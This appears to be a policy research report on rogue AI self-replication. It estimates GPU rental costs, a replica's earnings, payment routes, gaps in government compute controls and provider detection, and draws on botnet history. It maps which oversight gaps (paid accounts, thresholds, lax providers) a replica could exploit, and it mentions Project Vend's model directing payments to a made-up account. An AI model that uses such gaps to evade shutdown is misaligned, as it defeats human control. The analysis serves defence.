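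In November 2026 Commerce did adopt a rule on renting computing power, but for a different purpose. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop customers from getting around limits on chip exports by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It took effect on November 19, and data centres already serving such customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

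"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, in one data centre or several linked ones. Nvidia's A100, the GPU on which Air and colleagues ran their smaller models, is rated at 4,992 units, so the threshold is about 2,400 A100s. A replica running on one A100 would use 0.04% of that, and a thousand replicas in the same data centre would use 42%. They would count towards the total only if they were working for a company from one of the listed countries.

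The European Union's AI Act puts duties on organisations that develop or use AI systems, but it does not generally require identity checks for people who rent GPUs. China's stricter Cybersecurity Law requires many online services to collect users' real identities, and the country's large cloud companies ask customers for identification. No international agreement makes these rules uniform, so a country's strict rules mainly protect its own providers from misuse.

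### What a month of computing costs

Air and colleagues put the price of one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. Newer price surveys are broadly consistent with this. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which tracks listed prices at 75 providers, gives a November median of $1.60 an hour for a group of GPUs that includes the A100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows that customers renting Nvidia's faster H100 in October paid much less than providers were advertising.

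| Basis of the price | Per GPU-hour | One GPU for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, A100, low | $1.00 | $720 |
| Sarı, median for the A100's group | $1.60 | $1,152 |
| Air and colleagues, A100, high | $2.00 | $1,440 |
| EconoTimes, H100, transactions | $2.74 | $1,973 |
| EconoTimes, H100, advertised | $3.53 | $2,542 |

Sarı's group also includes the H100, so an A100 alone may well cost less than the median. Larger models cost much more to run. Air and colleagues give $5 to $8 an hour for the pair of H100s that Qwen3.5-122B needs, or $3,600 to $5,760 for 30 days. GLM-5.3's weights alone need 160 gigabytes at 4 bits, which would fill two H100s and leave no working memory. A more realistic set-up with four H100s would cost about $7,900 at EconoTimes' transaction price.

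Rents have risen for some chips and fallen for others. The median for the A100's group rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 two years later. Over the same period, the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, while the rent for the newest chips more than doubled to $5.45. The rent for a given level of ability has probably still fallen, because smaller models can now do what larger ones used to. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 beat Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s at about a quarter of the price.

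Even a model with enough money may not find a machine to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that in early 2026 every type of GPU available without a long contract had sold out. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, by contrast, describes a sudden surplus. A shortage would hurt a replica more than a company, since customers with long contracts keep their machines while everyone else waits. But it would only delay the replica until machines became available again.

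### How much would a replica have to earn?

A replica on one GPU rented at $1.60 an hour would pay $38.40 a day. Suppose it takes on small jobs that pay $20 each and does half of them well enough to be paid. It would have to attempt about four jobs a day to cover the rent, or eight if it succeeded only a quarter of the time. These figures leave out transaction fees, refunds and any paid tools.

One GPU can work on several jobs at once, which makes the target easier to reach. An 80-gigabyte GPU can hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and seven contexts of 32,000 tokens each. If the replica ran seven jobs at once, each would have to earn only about $5.50 a day, which is less than most people in rich countries earn in an hour.

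A replica needs more money to spread than to keep itself running. If it sets up another replica every ten days, and each new one takes five days to begin earning, the parent must pay $384 to run itself for those ten days and $192 to run the new replica for its first five. That is $57.60 a day, 50% more than the parent needs to run only itself. If providers closed accounts quickly, replicas would also lose their prepaid credit and spend a larger share of their time in the first few days, before they earn anything.

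Better models would do this work more easily, but a replica's competitors could use them too. Anyone can download the same weights and offer the same service, and a company that fills its GPUs with requests from thousands of customers can charge less than a replica on one machine. Competition should therefore push the price of work that an open-weight model can do towards the cost of running the model, which leaves little profit for a replica that also has to hide. This is a better reason to expect replicas to keep having trouble earning money than the business mistakes current models make.

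The argument has limits because markets take time to adjust. Many customers pay for a finished job without knowing or caring that a cheap model could have done it. A replica that found enough of those customers could earn more than its rent for months.

### What agents have earned so far

In published tests, AI agents started out poor at running businesses and improved quickly, but none of these tests shows an open-weight model paying its own rent. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and lost money. It sold some goods below cost, gave discounts when staff asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models with better tools made a profit in most weeks.

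Project Vend is the most realistic of these tests because the customers and the money were real, but the conditions favored the model. The customers were Anthropic staff, who were friendly though sometimes mischievous. People stocked the shelves, and the company provided the premises, accounts and computing power.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the second version, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,018 in early 2026, a profit of roughly $620 per 30 days. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the same period, finished with $4,432, a profit of about $320 per 30 days.

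GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, which take up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a replica would need at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs. Five H100s at EconoTimes' transaction price would cost $9,864 for 30 days, about thirty times the simulated profit. Running one vending machine would keep such a server busy for only a small part of the day, so the model might cover the rent by running thirty equally profitable businesses. But it would have to find them, and real businesses involve landlords, suppliers and tax offices that expect to deal with a person.

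Freelance work would suit a replica better because it needs no premises. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 projects that human freelancers had already done for pay. The projects included animation, architecture and data analysis. The best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of them and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $144,000 or so.

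That is $7.17 for each project attempted. At this rate, an agent would have to attempt about 160 projects every 30 days to pay $1,152 in rent. If it succeeded ten times as often on projects of the same value, 16 attempts would be enough. Later models have done better than Manus, so the October 2025 figure is weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

A success rate on a test also doesn't account for how clients respond to failure. Freelance sites display ratings, so an agent that failed 39 jobs out of 40 would soon stop getting hired, while one that succeeded at nine jobs in ten might get steady work. Income could therefore rise much faster than ability once an agent became reliable enough to keep its clients, much as the chance of completing a long chain of steps rises faster than the reliability of each step.

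All of the named models except GLM-5 have closed weights, and Manus is an agent built on other companies' models. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by several months. Those that fit on a single GPU are weaker still, so the cheapest replicas to run are the least likely to earn enough to cover their costs.

A model could also earn money through crime. If it stole or committed fraud, it would not have to compete on price or satisfy clients, so it could earn more than the evidence about honest work suggests. But victims would complain, and police and banks would have a reason to trace the money.

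### Holding and spending the money

A program can hold money more easily than it can open a bank account. Banks open accounts for people and registered organisations, and check their identities. Holding a digital currency such as Bitcoin requires only a secret key, a string of characters that any program can store. Creating a Bitcoin wallet was too hard for the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023, but it would be easy for a current model.

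Many digital payments now use stablecoins, digital currencies whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A replica that kept its money in stablecoins would be less exposed to the sharp price swings of other cryptocurrencies. Visa, Mastercard and Google each announced a system in 2025 that lets AI agents make payments. These systems generally rely on a person or company to authorise the agent's spending, so they leave a record of who is responsible. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase instead built x402, which lets software pay for an online service in stablecoins without first opening an account with the provider.

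Such systems make payment less of a technical problem, but payments can still be stopped. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze coins held at a particular address, and they have often done so at the request of police. Under the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, covered issuers must be able to block and freeze payments when legally required. Exchanges that turn digital currency into ordinary money usually have to identify their customers and can lock their accounts. Banks can freeze deposits and refuse transfers.

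Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but a replica still has to pay a company that owns GPUs. If that company accepts only cards or bank transfers, the replica must first go through an exchange or a person. If the company accepts digital currency directly, the payment may involve no bank, and the company's own checks become the main safeguard.

Freezing also requires someone to identify which money belongs to a replica, and a payment of $38 a day for computing looks like thousands of others. Investigators who find one replica may be able to trace its payments to others that share its wallet, so replicas that pool their money would be easier to shut down together. Separate wallets would limit that risk but would also prevent successful replicas from paying the rent of unsuccessful ones.

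*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more direct control, which would require AI agents that take economically significant actions to belong to a registered legal entity and show credentials when they make a deal. Businesses would have to check those credentials, much as banks check their customers. Possible penalties include shutting unregistered agents out of legitimate finance and holding businesses partly liable for the harm if they fail to check. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

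The proposal would give a business a clear reason to turn away an unregistered agent. But people shopping for themselves would face only the checks they face today, so a business would have to know that its customer was an agent before it asked for the credentials. Providers could avoid this problem by requiring proof of identity from every customer who rents a GPU, but honest customers would then face delays and have less privacy.

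### Could governments close off rented computing?

AI safety researchers disagree about how easily governments and cloud companies could stop a rogue system from paying for computing power. Some think it would be relatively easy because, although income from crime may be hard to cut off, spending it on GPUs means dealing with a fairly small number of companies that governments can regulate. They also argue that a larger operation is easier to detect, and that if governments could agree to slow down AI development as a whole, they could presumably agree to keep rogue systems out of the market too.

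Others reply that very large numbers of GPUs, including privately owned gaming cards, are already untracked, and that a customer can rent many of them with little or no proof of identity. Countries would have to act together, because a few with lax rules could undo the efforts of the rest. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR tentatively concluded that no decisive barrier would prevent large-scale rogue replication.

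The two sides are partly talking about different amounts of computing. Researchers who doubt that governments could cut rogue systems off from computing entirely still accept that governments could deny them most of it. They claim only that human-level systems might be hard to remove completely. This is reassuring if the goal is to stop a rogue system from competing with a leading AI company, but not if the goal is to have no replicas at all.

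Published proposals for monitoring cloud customers mostly concern large users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies check the identity and plans of customers above set amounts of computing, and refuse to let unverified customers go over those amounts. Under *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), providers would report each customer's total to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year, using the formula

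computing used = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. Running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its main reporting threshold for training a model at 10²⁶ operations, which would take one replica more than 25,000 years at this rate.

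Regulators set such high thresholds because they were worried about companies training powerful new models, which takes thousands of chips. A threshold low enough to cover one replica would also cover students, small companies and hobbyists.

Both *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warn that a customer can divide its work among several providers. The first suggests that providers share information so that someone can add up a customer's total use. That would help against a company training one large model in pieces, but much less against replicas, which are separate to begin with. Replicas could be linked only if their accounts shared a name, a payment source or some pattern of behaviour.

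A universal identity check for GPU rentals would be more relevant than a threshold. Even an imperfect check would help. If each provider's check blocked 90% of replicas' attempts to open accounts, and the attempts were independent, a replica would need ten attempts on average, and each would give a provider something to investigate. But the benefit depends heavily on coverage. If one provider in twenty made no check and a replica could find it, the checks at the other nineteen would hardly slow the replica down.

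Present evidence favors the view that small-scale rental is hard to close off. The US rules are unfinished or aimed at much larger users, and providers' own practices vary too much to form a barrier. That could change quickly if governments decided it mattered, because banks already use identity checks. Such checks would do little about gaming computers that people already own or machines that a model has broken into.

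### A willing person

Both obstacles mostly disappear if a person opens the account in their own name, passes any identity check and pays by card. Many people could afford the $1,152 a month for one GPU, and a short experiment costs far less. Air and colleagues' chain of attacks from Canada to India used four GPUs for less than three hours, which would cost about $21 at $2 an hour per GPU.

A helper might be a criminal who expects a profit, a researcher who takes too many risks, or someone who believes that the model deserves to be free. Some helpers may not realise what they are helping. Some evidence suggests that people will give money to an AI system for fun. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Truth Terminal was not a rogue replica, because its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after it and reviewed its posts.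 But $50,000 would be enough to rent an A100 for about three and a half years at Sarı's median price.

This matters most when someone releases a model deliberately, because the model then has a helper from the start. Tests of whether a model can open an account or earn enough to rent machines are of little use for assessing that case.

Human help is harder to scale than software, however. A thousand replicas would cost about $1.15 million a month, more than almost any enthusiast could pay, so a large population would still need its own income or stolen machines. One person who opened hundreds of accounts would also attract attention.

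A helper also gives the authorities someone to find. Police can question a person, seize their money and threaten them with prison, none of which works on a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes identity checks that would also cover a company's real owners, its key staff and the stated purpose of its work, making it harder for a helper to hide behind a company. The checks wouldn't stop someone from renting a GPU under their own name, but they could make that person consider who will be held responsible for what runs on it.

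## How quickly is misused computing noticed and stopped?

Cloud companies sometimes notice misused machines on the first day, but the misuse can continue for weeks afterwards, and some of it goes unnoticed for years. How long it lasts depends largely on who is paying. If criminals hijack a company's account, the company gets an unexpected bill, but nobody has a reason to investigate a customer who rents a GPU, runs a language model and pays on time.

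The closest well-studied comparison is illicit cryptocurrency mining. Miners run long series of calculations, and the currency's network pays them in new coins. The computing often costs more than the coins are worth, so criminals run mining software on other people's machines. Like a replica, a miner needs the machine to keep working hard for as long as possible, whereas a data thief can leave once the files are copied.

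### What each party can see

A cloud provider can see where a customer logs in from, which machines the customer starts, how much they cost and how much data they send, but it knows less about what the programs they run are for. The customer can look inside the machines and ask whether anyone in the company started a particular program. A network operator can see how much traffic passes and where it goes, but encryption usually hides the contents.

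*STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, lists unusual processor or GPU activity as a common sign of cryptocurrency mining, "especially on idle systems". A GPU running at full load overnight is suspicious in an accounting firm but ordinary in a research laboratory. Google Cloud therefore advises customers to label projects meant for heavy computing and to set alerts for unexpected cost increases. A company that does this can immediately investigate any busy GPU outside the labelled projects.

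According to *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016), hosting companies typically learn of abuse only when somebody reports it, and their responses range from vigilant to negligent. That finding is ten years old and mostly concerns abuse such as spam and phishing sites, which harm strangers who then complain, whereas a miner mainly harms whoever pays for the machine. A replica that attacked other machines would give strangers something to report, but one that did freelance work might not.

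### How fast do providers catch miners?

In 2021 Google studied 50 compromised machines on its cloud and found that intruders had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency. SC Magazine reports that in 58% of cases the mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in. Google concluded that a person could almost never intervene in time, and recommended automatic responses.

A campaign against customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in November 2025 was nearly as fast. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, the intruders had cryptocurrency miners running within ten minutes of getting in, and they tried to start GPU machines as well as ordinary ones. AWS's engineers recognised the campaign because they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, which no single victim could have compared. Comparing accounts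 might also help a provider find replicas of a model that behave alike.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Amazon first detected the mining campaign on November 2. AWS gives the same date for the campaign's start, but may have dated it from the first sighting, so detection may have taken longer than the hours these dates imply. The intruders had posted their mining software on a public site four days before November 2. In December, at least four weeks after Amazon detected the campaign, The Hacker News still described it as ongoing.

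One reason is that the provider often leaves the response to the customer. AWS alerted the victims and told them how to clean up. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* states that Google is responsible only for detecting mining and notifying the customer. If the warning arrives on a Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the mining continues all weekend.

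*Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes a similar delay on a university network in early 2018. Mining there set off about seven alerts a day, probably from the same few devices and users. At that rate, the six weeks of observation would have produced about 300 alerts. The university introduced countermeasures in February, and mining then became harder to find, so we can't tell from the later figures how much of it stopped.

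Researchers have also concentrated on detection. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 13 earlier systems for catching cryptocurrency miners and found that only one also offered a way to deal with the infection. Their own system looks for suspicious machines, then for the program responsible, and can then stop the program and remove whatever would restart it. In tests on 123 real mining programs, the first stage had an accuracy score of 96% and the second 92%, and the system added only 0.06% to the processor's load. They also mention a miner called WatchDog that operated undetected for two years.

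### Two weeks, for the intrusions that somebody finds

The best-known figures for dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, come from the security company Mandiant. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) breaks the figures down by who discovered the intrusion.

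| Intrusions | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | 14 days |
| Discovered by the victim | 9 days |
| Reported to the victim by an outsider | 25 days |
| Espionage | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days |

The overall median was 11 days in 2024. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to the large number of espionage and North Korean cases.

The North Korean cases offer a comparison for a replica with a fraudulent account. These workers use stolen identities to get hired, so the employer gives them access and most of what they do looks like normal work. That is probably much of why they last so long.

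Mandiant's data also suggests that replicas might last longer than ordinary intruders. In 14% of cases, the victim found out because the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. A replica that used the victim's machines only for computing power would not need to do that.

The figures leave out every intrusion that nobody has discovered. Suppose intruders enter 100 companies and 70 eventually find out, half of them within 14 days. An investigator who sees only the 70 discovered cases will report a median of 14 days. But only 35 of the 100 companies found their intruder within 14 days, so the true median is longer.

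A different problem is that Mandiant's cases probably underrepresent mining. Companies hire outside investigators for serious incidents, but someone who finds a miner on one server may just delete it. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which uses Mandiant's cases from the second half of 2025, intruders went after data in 73% of cloud-related incidents and hijacked computing services in 5%. The report's examples of hijacking involve sending phishing messages, not mining. Most intruders in Google's 2021 sample mined cryptocurrency, but that sample came from compromised machines on Google's own cloud. The difference probably reflects who collected the cases more than any decline in mining.

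So the two-week median doesn't measure how long miners last, let alone replicas. I expect the time to be shorter on a cloud account, where every hour of computing appears on the bill, but it could easily be longer on a company's own server, which has no such bill.

Even so, the median gives a rough idea of how much faster defenders would have to be. If defenders had the same chance of finding a replica each day and removed it immediately, a median of 14 days would mean an average life of about 20 days. If each replica took ten days to set up another, the population would then grow. To make it shrink, defenders would have to bring the median below about seven days.

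### Theft of AI services and GPU servers

Criminals have recently begun stealing access to AI much as they steal computing for mining. They take a company's password or access key for an AI service, use the service or resell access to it, and leave the company with the bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that it has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, and *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day.

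*LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or roughly $125,000 an hour. A company that checks its spending once a day would notice a bill this large, but too late. An automatic spending limit would have helped more than faster investigation.

A single replica on one GPU would add only about $38 a day to its victim's bill. A small firm that had never rented a GPU should notice the charge, but for a company that spends $1 million a month on cloud computing, it is an increase of about 0.1%. Checking the bill is therefore a good way to detect large thefts but a much weaker way to detect the theft of a single GPU.

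An open-weight replica could not use stolen access to a closed model to run its own weights. An agent that relies on a model elsewhere could use that access, but the AI company can block the account. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese article by Long Yue about a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports that some sellers of stolen accounts promise a free replacement if an account is blocked, which suggests that such blocks are fairly common.

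Hultquist also said that criminals and state-backed hackers were breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own AI models there at the victims' expense, which is closer to what a replica would do. These intrusions show that running a model on stolen computing power is already practical, although people directed them, so they are not cases of self-replication. Hultquist warned that a company that has just installed a lot of AI equipment may mistake a sudden jump in computing for normal use.

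*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers automated some of this theft by building an AI agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

It is hard to tell how common this is. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike recorded a 171% increase in cloud-focused crime in the year to June 2026. The criminals' aims included mining capacity and access to language models. Part of the increase may reflect better detection. The findings Sugue reports come from incident response, so they too leave out victims who haven't noticed.

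### Why a language model is harder to recognise than a miner

Google's service for detecting cryptocurrency mining shows how much defenders rely on knowing what they are looking for. Google treats five kinds of finding as positive signs of mining, and all five depend on something specific to mining, such as a connection to a known mining address or a match with known mining software. Three other kinds of finding are early warnings about the account, such as a leaked password or sudden activity in a dormant account. Only those three would carry over directly to a stolen machine running a language model.

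Air and colleagues list the signs their replicas produced: large file transfers, unusual GPU load, new programs for running a model, and network scanning, which means probing other machines to see what they are and how to reach them. Scanning is probably the most useful of these signs. Large transfers and busy GPUs are routine in AI work, but most people who rent a GPU to run a model have no reason to probe strangers' computers.

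A provider could try to recognise the weights themselves, because an open-weight model's files are public and identical copies are easy to match. But a match would show only that somebody is running a popular model, which is one of the main things GPU customers pay to do. A match for mining software is much more informative because Google's terms, for example, forbid mining on its cloud even by paying customers, so the provider does not have to work out what the customer intended.

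A replica could also be easier for defenders to notice than a miner, which only has to run calculations. To earn money or spread, a replica has to do things that other people see, such as sending messages and opening accounts, and they would see its mistakes too.

### The cost of false alarms

Honest customers look so similar to replicas that even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company hosts 100,000 GPU machines, and 20 of them are running unauthorised replicas. Its detector catches 90% of the replicas and wrongly flags 1% of the other machines. The company gets 18 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

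If checking an alarm takes half an hour, the company needs about 500 hours of work to find 18 replicas. If it instead switches off every flagged machine automatically, it interrupts about 1,000 honest customers, some of whom will lose days of work and move to a competitor.

Laboratory results can hide this problem. Park and colleagues' 96% and 92% are F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Our invented detector would score 94% in a test with equal numbers of infected and clean machines, but the same detector would score 3.5% in the invented cloud, where replicas are rare.

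A further check on each alarm helps a great deal. If it confirms 80% of the correct alarms and only 2% of the false ones, the company is left with about 14 real cases and 20 false alarms. A small team could handle these in a few days, though the company now misses six replicas instead of two. Park and colleagues' system similarly looks for additional evidence of an infection before it stops a program. For replicas, the best check may be simply to ask the account's owner whether they started the machine.

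### Who has a reason to investigate?

Asking the account owner about misuse works only if the owner is a victim. If the account is fraudulent or paid-for, the person who answers may have set up the replica, or the listed owner may not exist.

| Kind of use | Who loses money | Who would want to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked cloud account | The customer, or the provider if it waives the bill | Both |
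| Hijacked server on the victim's premises | The victim, through electricity and slower work | The victim, if anyone is watching the machine |
| Account with a stolen card | Usually the provider, once the cardholder disputes the charge | The provider and the bank |
| Paid-for account | Nobody | Probably nobody, unless outsiders complain |

Google has taken on extra financial risk from one kind of hijacking, cryptocurrency mining. If it fails to warn a customer on one of its paid security plans about mining on covered machines, the customer can claim up to $1 million of credit in any 12 months. The credit covers costs only until Google sends a warning, so the customer then has a strong reason to act. Customers must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so anyone who took 122 days to find it would be too late.

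The programme covers only mining. Providers could offer the same protection against any unauthorised use of GPUs, which would give them a financial reason to look for hijacked machines running language models. The broader protection would cost more to offer, since providers would have to judge more ambiguous cases.

No such scheme would help with a paid account, because the provider earns money from the replica. Closing the account on weak evidence costs revenue and may wrong an honest customer. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that cheap hosting attracts both legitimate and malicious users, and recommended that independent researchers monitor each host's rate of abuse and that hosts keep it below a set limit. That could make negligent hosts answer complaints faster. But it would not press a host to remove a replica that pays its bills and attacks nobody, because that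 replica would not add to the host's recorded rate of abuse.

### Noticing, attributing and acting

Stopping a replica requires somebody to notice unusual activity, work out whether it is legitimate, and switch the replica off. The last step is the most robust, because a cloud company can cut the power to a machine in its own data centre however capable the model becomes. But whether the company is willing to do this, and how soon, varies. The AWS campaign suggests that providers could do much better by automatically suspending suspicious new machines in a hijacked account instead of waiting for the customer to read an email.

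Detection of hijacked machines is fairly robust because the extra computing costs somebody money. A better model may do more with each GPU, but its computing still costs money. Owners can also quickly tell whether the use is legitimate, because they know what they ordered. Detection is much weaker on machines that nobody checks, but this is due to neglect rather than model capability.

When somebody pays for the computing, the weak point is attribution, or working out who is using it. Better detectors may not fix this, because a replica doing translation work may produce nearly the same activity as a small company doing the same work with the same model. To tell them apart, the provider needs information from outside the machine, such as a reliable identity check or a complaint. Complaints will probably become rarer as models make fewer clumsy mistakes, which would leave providers relying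 mostly on identity checks.

Stopping a replica quickly can also leave investigators with fewer copies to find. A replica that can copy itself within an hour may already have set up others by the time someone switches off its machine on the second day, and investigators need records of its connections to find them. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep such records for only 90 days, which should be enough for a replica caught in its first week but not for one that has been running for several months.

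## What do botnets show about surviving after discovery?

Botnets show that malicious software can survive for years on neglected machines, even after defenders have discovered it. A botnet is a group of compromised machines that someone controls without their owners' consent. Defenders rarely clean every machine, and usually disable the botnet by seizing the servers or web domains that send it instructions. A replica that ran its own model might not need instructions, so seizing a server might not stop it. But it would need much better hardware than ordinary malware does, so far fewer machines could host it.

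### A simple model of an outbreak

The example in the first section let a population of replicas double indefinitely, but real outbreaks run out of machines to infect. A simple model from epidemiology includes this limit. If I machines are infected out of N susceptible ones, then

change in I per day = bI(1 − I/N) − dI

Here b is the spread rate, the number of machines that each infected machine takes over per day when almost all the others are still clean, and d is the removal rate, the share of infected machines lost per day. The term 1 − I/N is the share of susceptible machines that are still clean, so spread slows as that share shrinks.

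At the start, I/N is close to zero, so the change is roughly (b − d)I. The outbreak grows only if b is greater than d.

Suppose 10,000 machines are susceptible and 100 are infected, with b = 0.3 and d = 0.1. The malware gains about 30 machines and loses 10 on the first day, and its population initially doubles about every three and a half days. At 5,000 machines, half the targets are already infected, so it gains 750 a day and loses 500. Growth stops at about 6,700 machines, where daily gains and losses are both about 670. In general, the population levels off at N(1 − d/b).

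Now suppose defenders raise d to 0.4 and nothing else changes. The malware still gains about 30 machines on the first day, but it loses 40. Its population halves about once a week and falls from 100 machines to about five after a month, even though the defenders never had to find every machine at once.

The model assumes that all susceptible machines are alike and that a cleaned machine can be reinfected. If owners also fix the flaw that let the malware in, N falls, leaving fewer machines for a recovering outbreak to infect.

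### Conficker's slow decline

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. A third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Late that month, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage web domains formed a group to stop the worm. Every day, infected machines looked for instructions at 250 new web domains, and later at 50,000. The group registered or blocked these domains before the worm's creators could use them. Two small mistakes in March let the creators update some of the infected machines, but the group mostly succeeded, and the creators eventually abandoned the worm.

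Their departure gave researchers an unusual chance to see how fast people clean up infected machines when no attacker is working against them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied almost six years of records from the domains that defenders controlled. Infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, because the copies could spread without instructions. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, with a range from about 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest.

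At the median rate of decline, 37% a year, the number of infected machines halves in about 18 months. Conficker was on more than five million computers at the start of 2011, and this rate would have left about 900,000 infected by September 2014, which fits the nearly one million that Asghari and colleagues found.

Researchers who studied the Conficker worm concluded that it probably stopped growing because it ran out of vulnerable machines, not because people got better at removing it. Several countries had national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them, but these countries did no better than the others. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did warn their customers told the researchers that some ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected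 soon after removing the worm.

Software updates seem to have mattered more. After allowing for differences in development, Conficker infections per vulnerable computer peaked about five and a half times as high in countries with a lot of unlicensed software as in countries with little, probably because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. In many countries Conficker also disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were probably less likely than average to replace their computers.

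Conficker's decline of 37% a year is about 0.13% a day. The median dwell time of two weeks in Mandiant's investigations would imply a removal rate of about 5% a day, almost forty times as fast. This comparison overstates the difference a little, because Conficker was still reinfecting some machines while owners cleaned others, so its true removal rate was higher than its net decline. But it shows how much removal depends on whether anyone is looking after the machine.

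Asghari and colleagues first tried to fit standard epidemic models to the data. For some countries, different combinations of spread and removal rates fitted equally well, so they measured the decline directly. Anyone estimating b and d from a graph of an AI outbreak would have the same problem.

### Fast spread and short lives

Mirai infected devices much faster than Conficker's victims cleaned theirs. It appeared on August 1, 2016 and took over home routers, cameras and video recorders, mostly by trying manufacturers' default passwords. It infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. It held 200,000 to 300,000 devices through September and peaked at about 600,000 in late November, when a new version exploited a flaw in some home routers.

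By the end of February 2017, only about 100,000 infected devices remained. The number had halved roughly every five weeks, falling about fifteen times as fast as Conficker's. One reason may be that a few internet companies served many of the victims. Ten networks had 44% of the infections in September 2016. Infections on the worst affected network, Telefónica Colombia, later fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the company acted against them. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack.

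The Hajime botnet infected many of the same kinds of devices but had no central server. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019), counted up to about 95,000 active devices at a time. The median infection lasted about five hours, which they attribute to devices often restarting and then being reinfected.

If half the infections disappear every five hours, d is about 0.14 per hour. Few copies of Hajime lasted long, so the botnet survived by replacing them. To keep a steady population, it had to infect devices as quickly as it lost them.

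This would be much harder for a language model. In Zhou and Freeman's study of cheap home devices, the fastest estimate for preparing one device was 28 hours. If devices dropped out as quickly as Hajime's did, only about 2% would last that long. The true figure could be higher, because updating Hajime's main program gave a device a new identity in the data, so some apparent losses may have been updates. Even so, the spread of small malware through home devices is weak evidence that a model could survive there.

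### What a takedown removes

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Each copy tried to reach an unregistered web domain and shut itself down if it got an answer. On the first day of the outbreak in May 2017, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the domain to track the worm and found that he had largely stopped it. This was very lucky, and defenders can't count on it happening again.

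Emotet shows that a successful takedown may not last. It spread mainly through email, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines it infected. In January 2021, after it had infected about 1.6 million computers, police in eight countries took control of its servers. In April they used the servers to remove Emotet from the machines that still had it. But the cleanup did not stop criminals who still knew how to build Emotet, and in November they rebuilt it with the help of another botnet, TrickBot.

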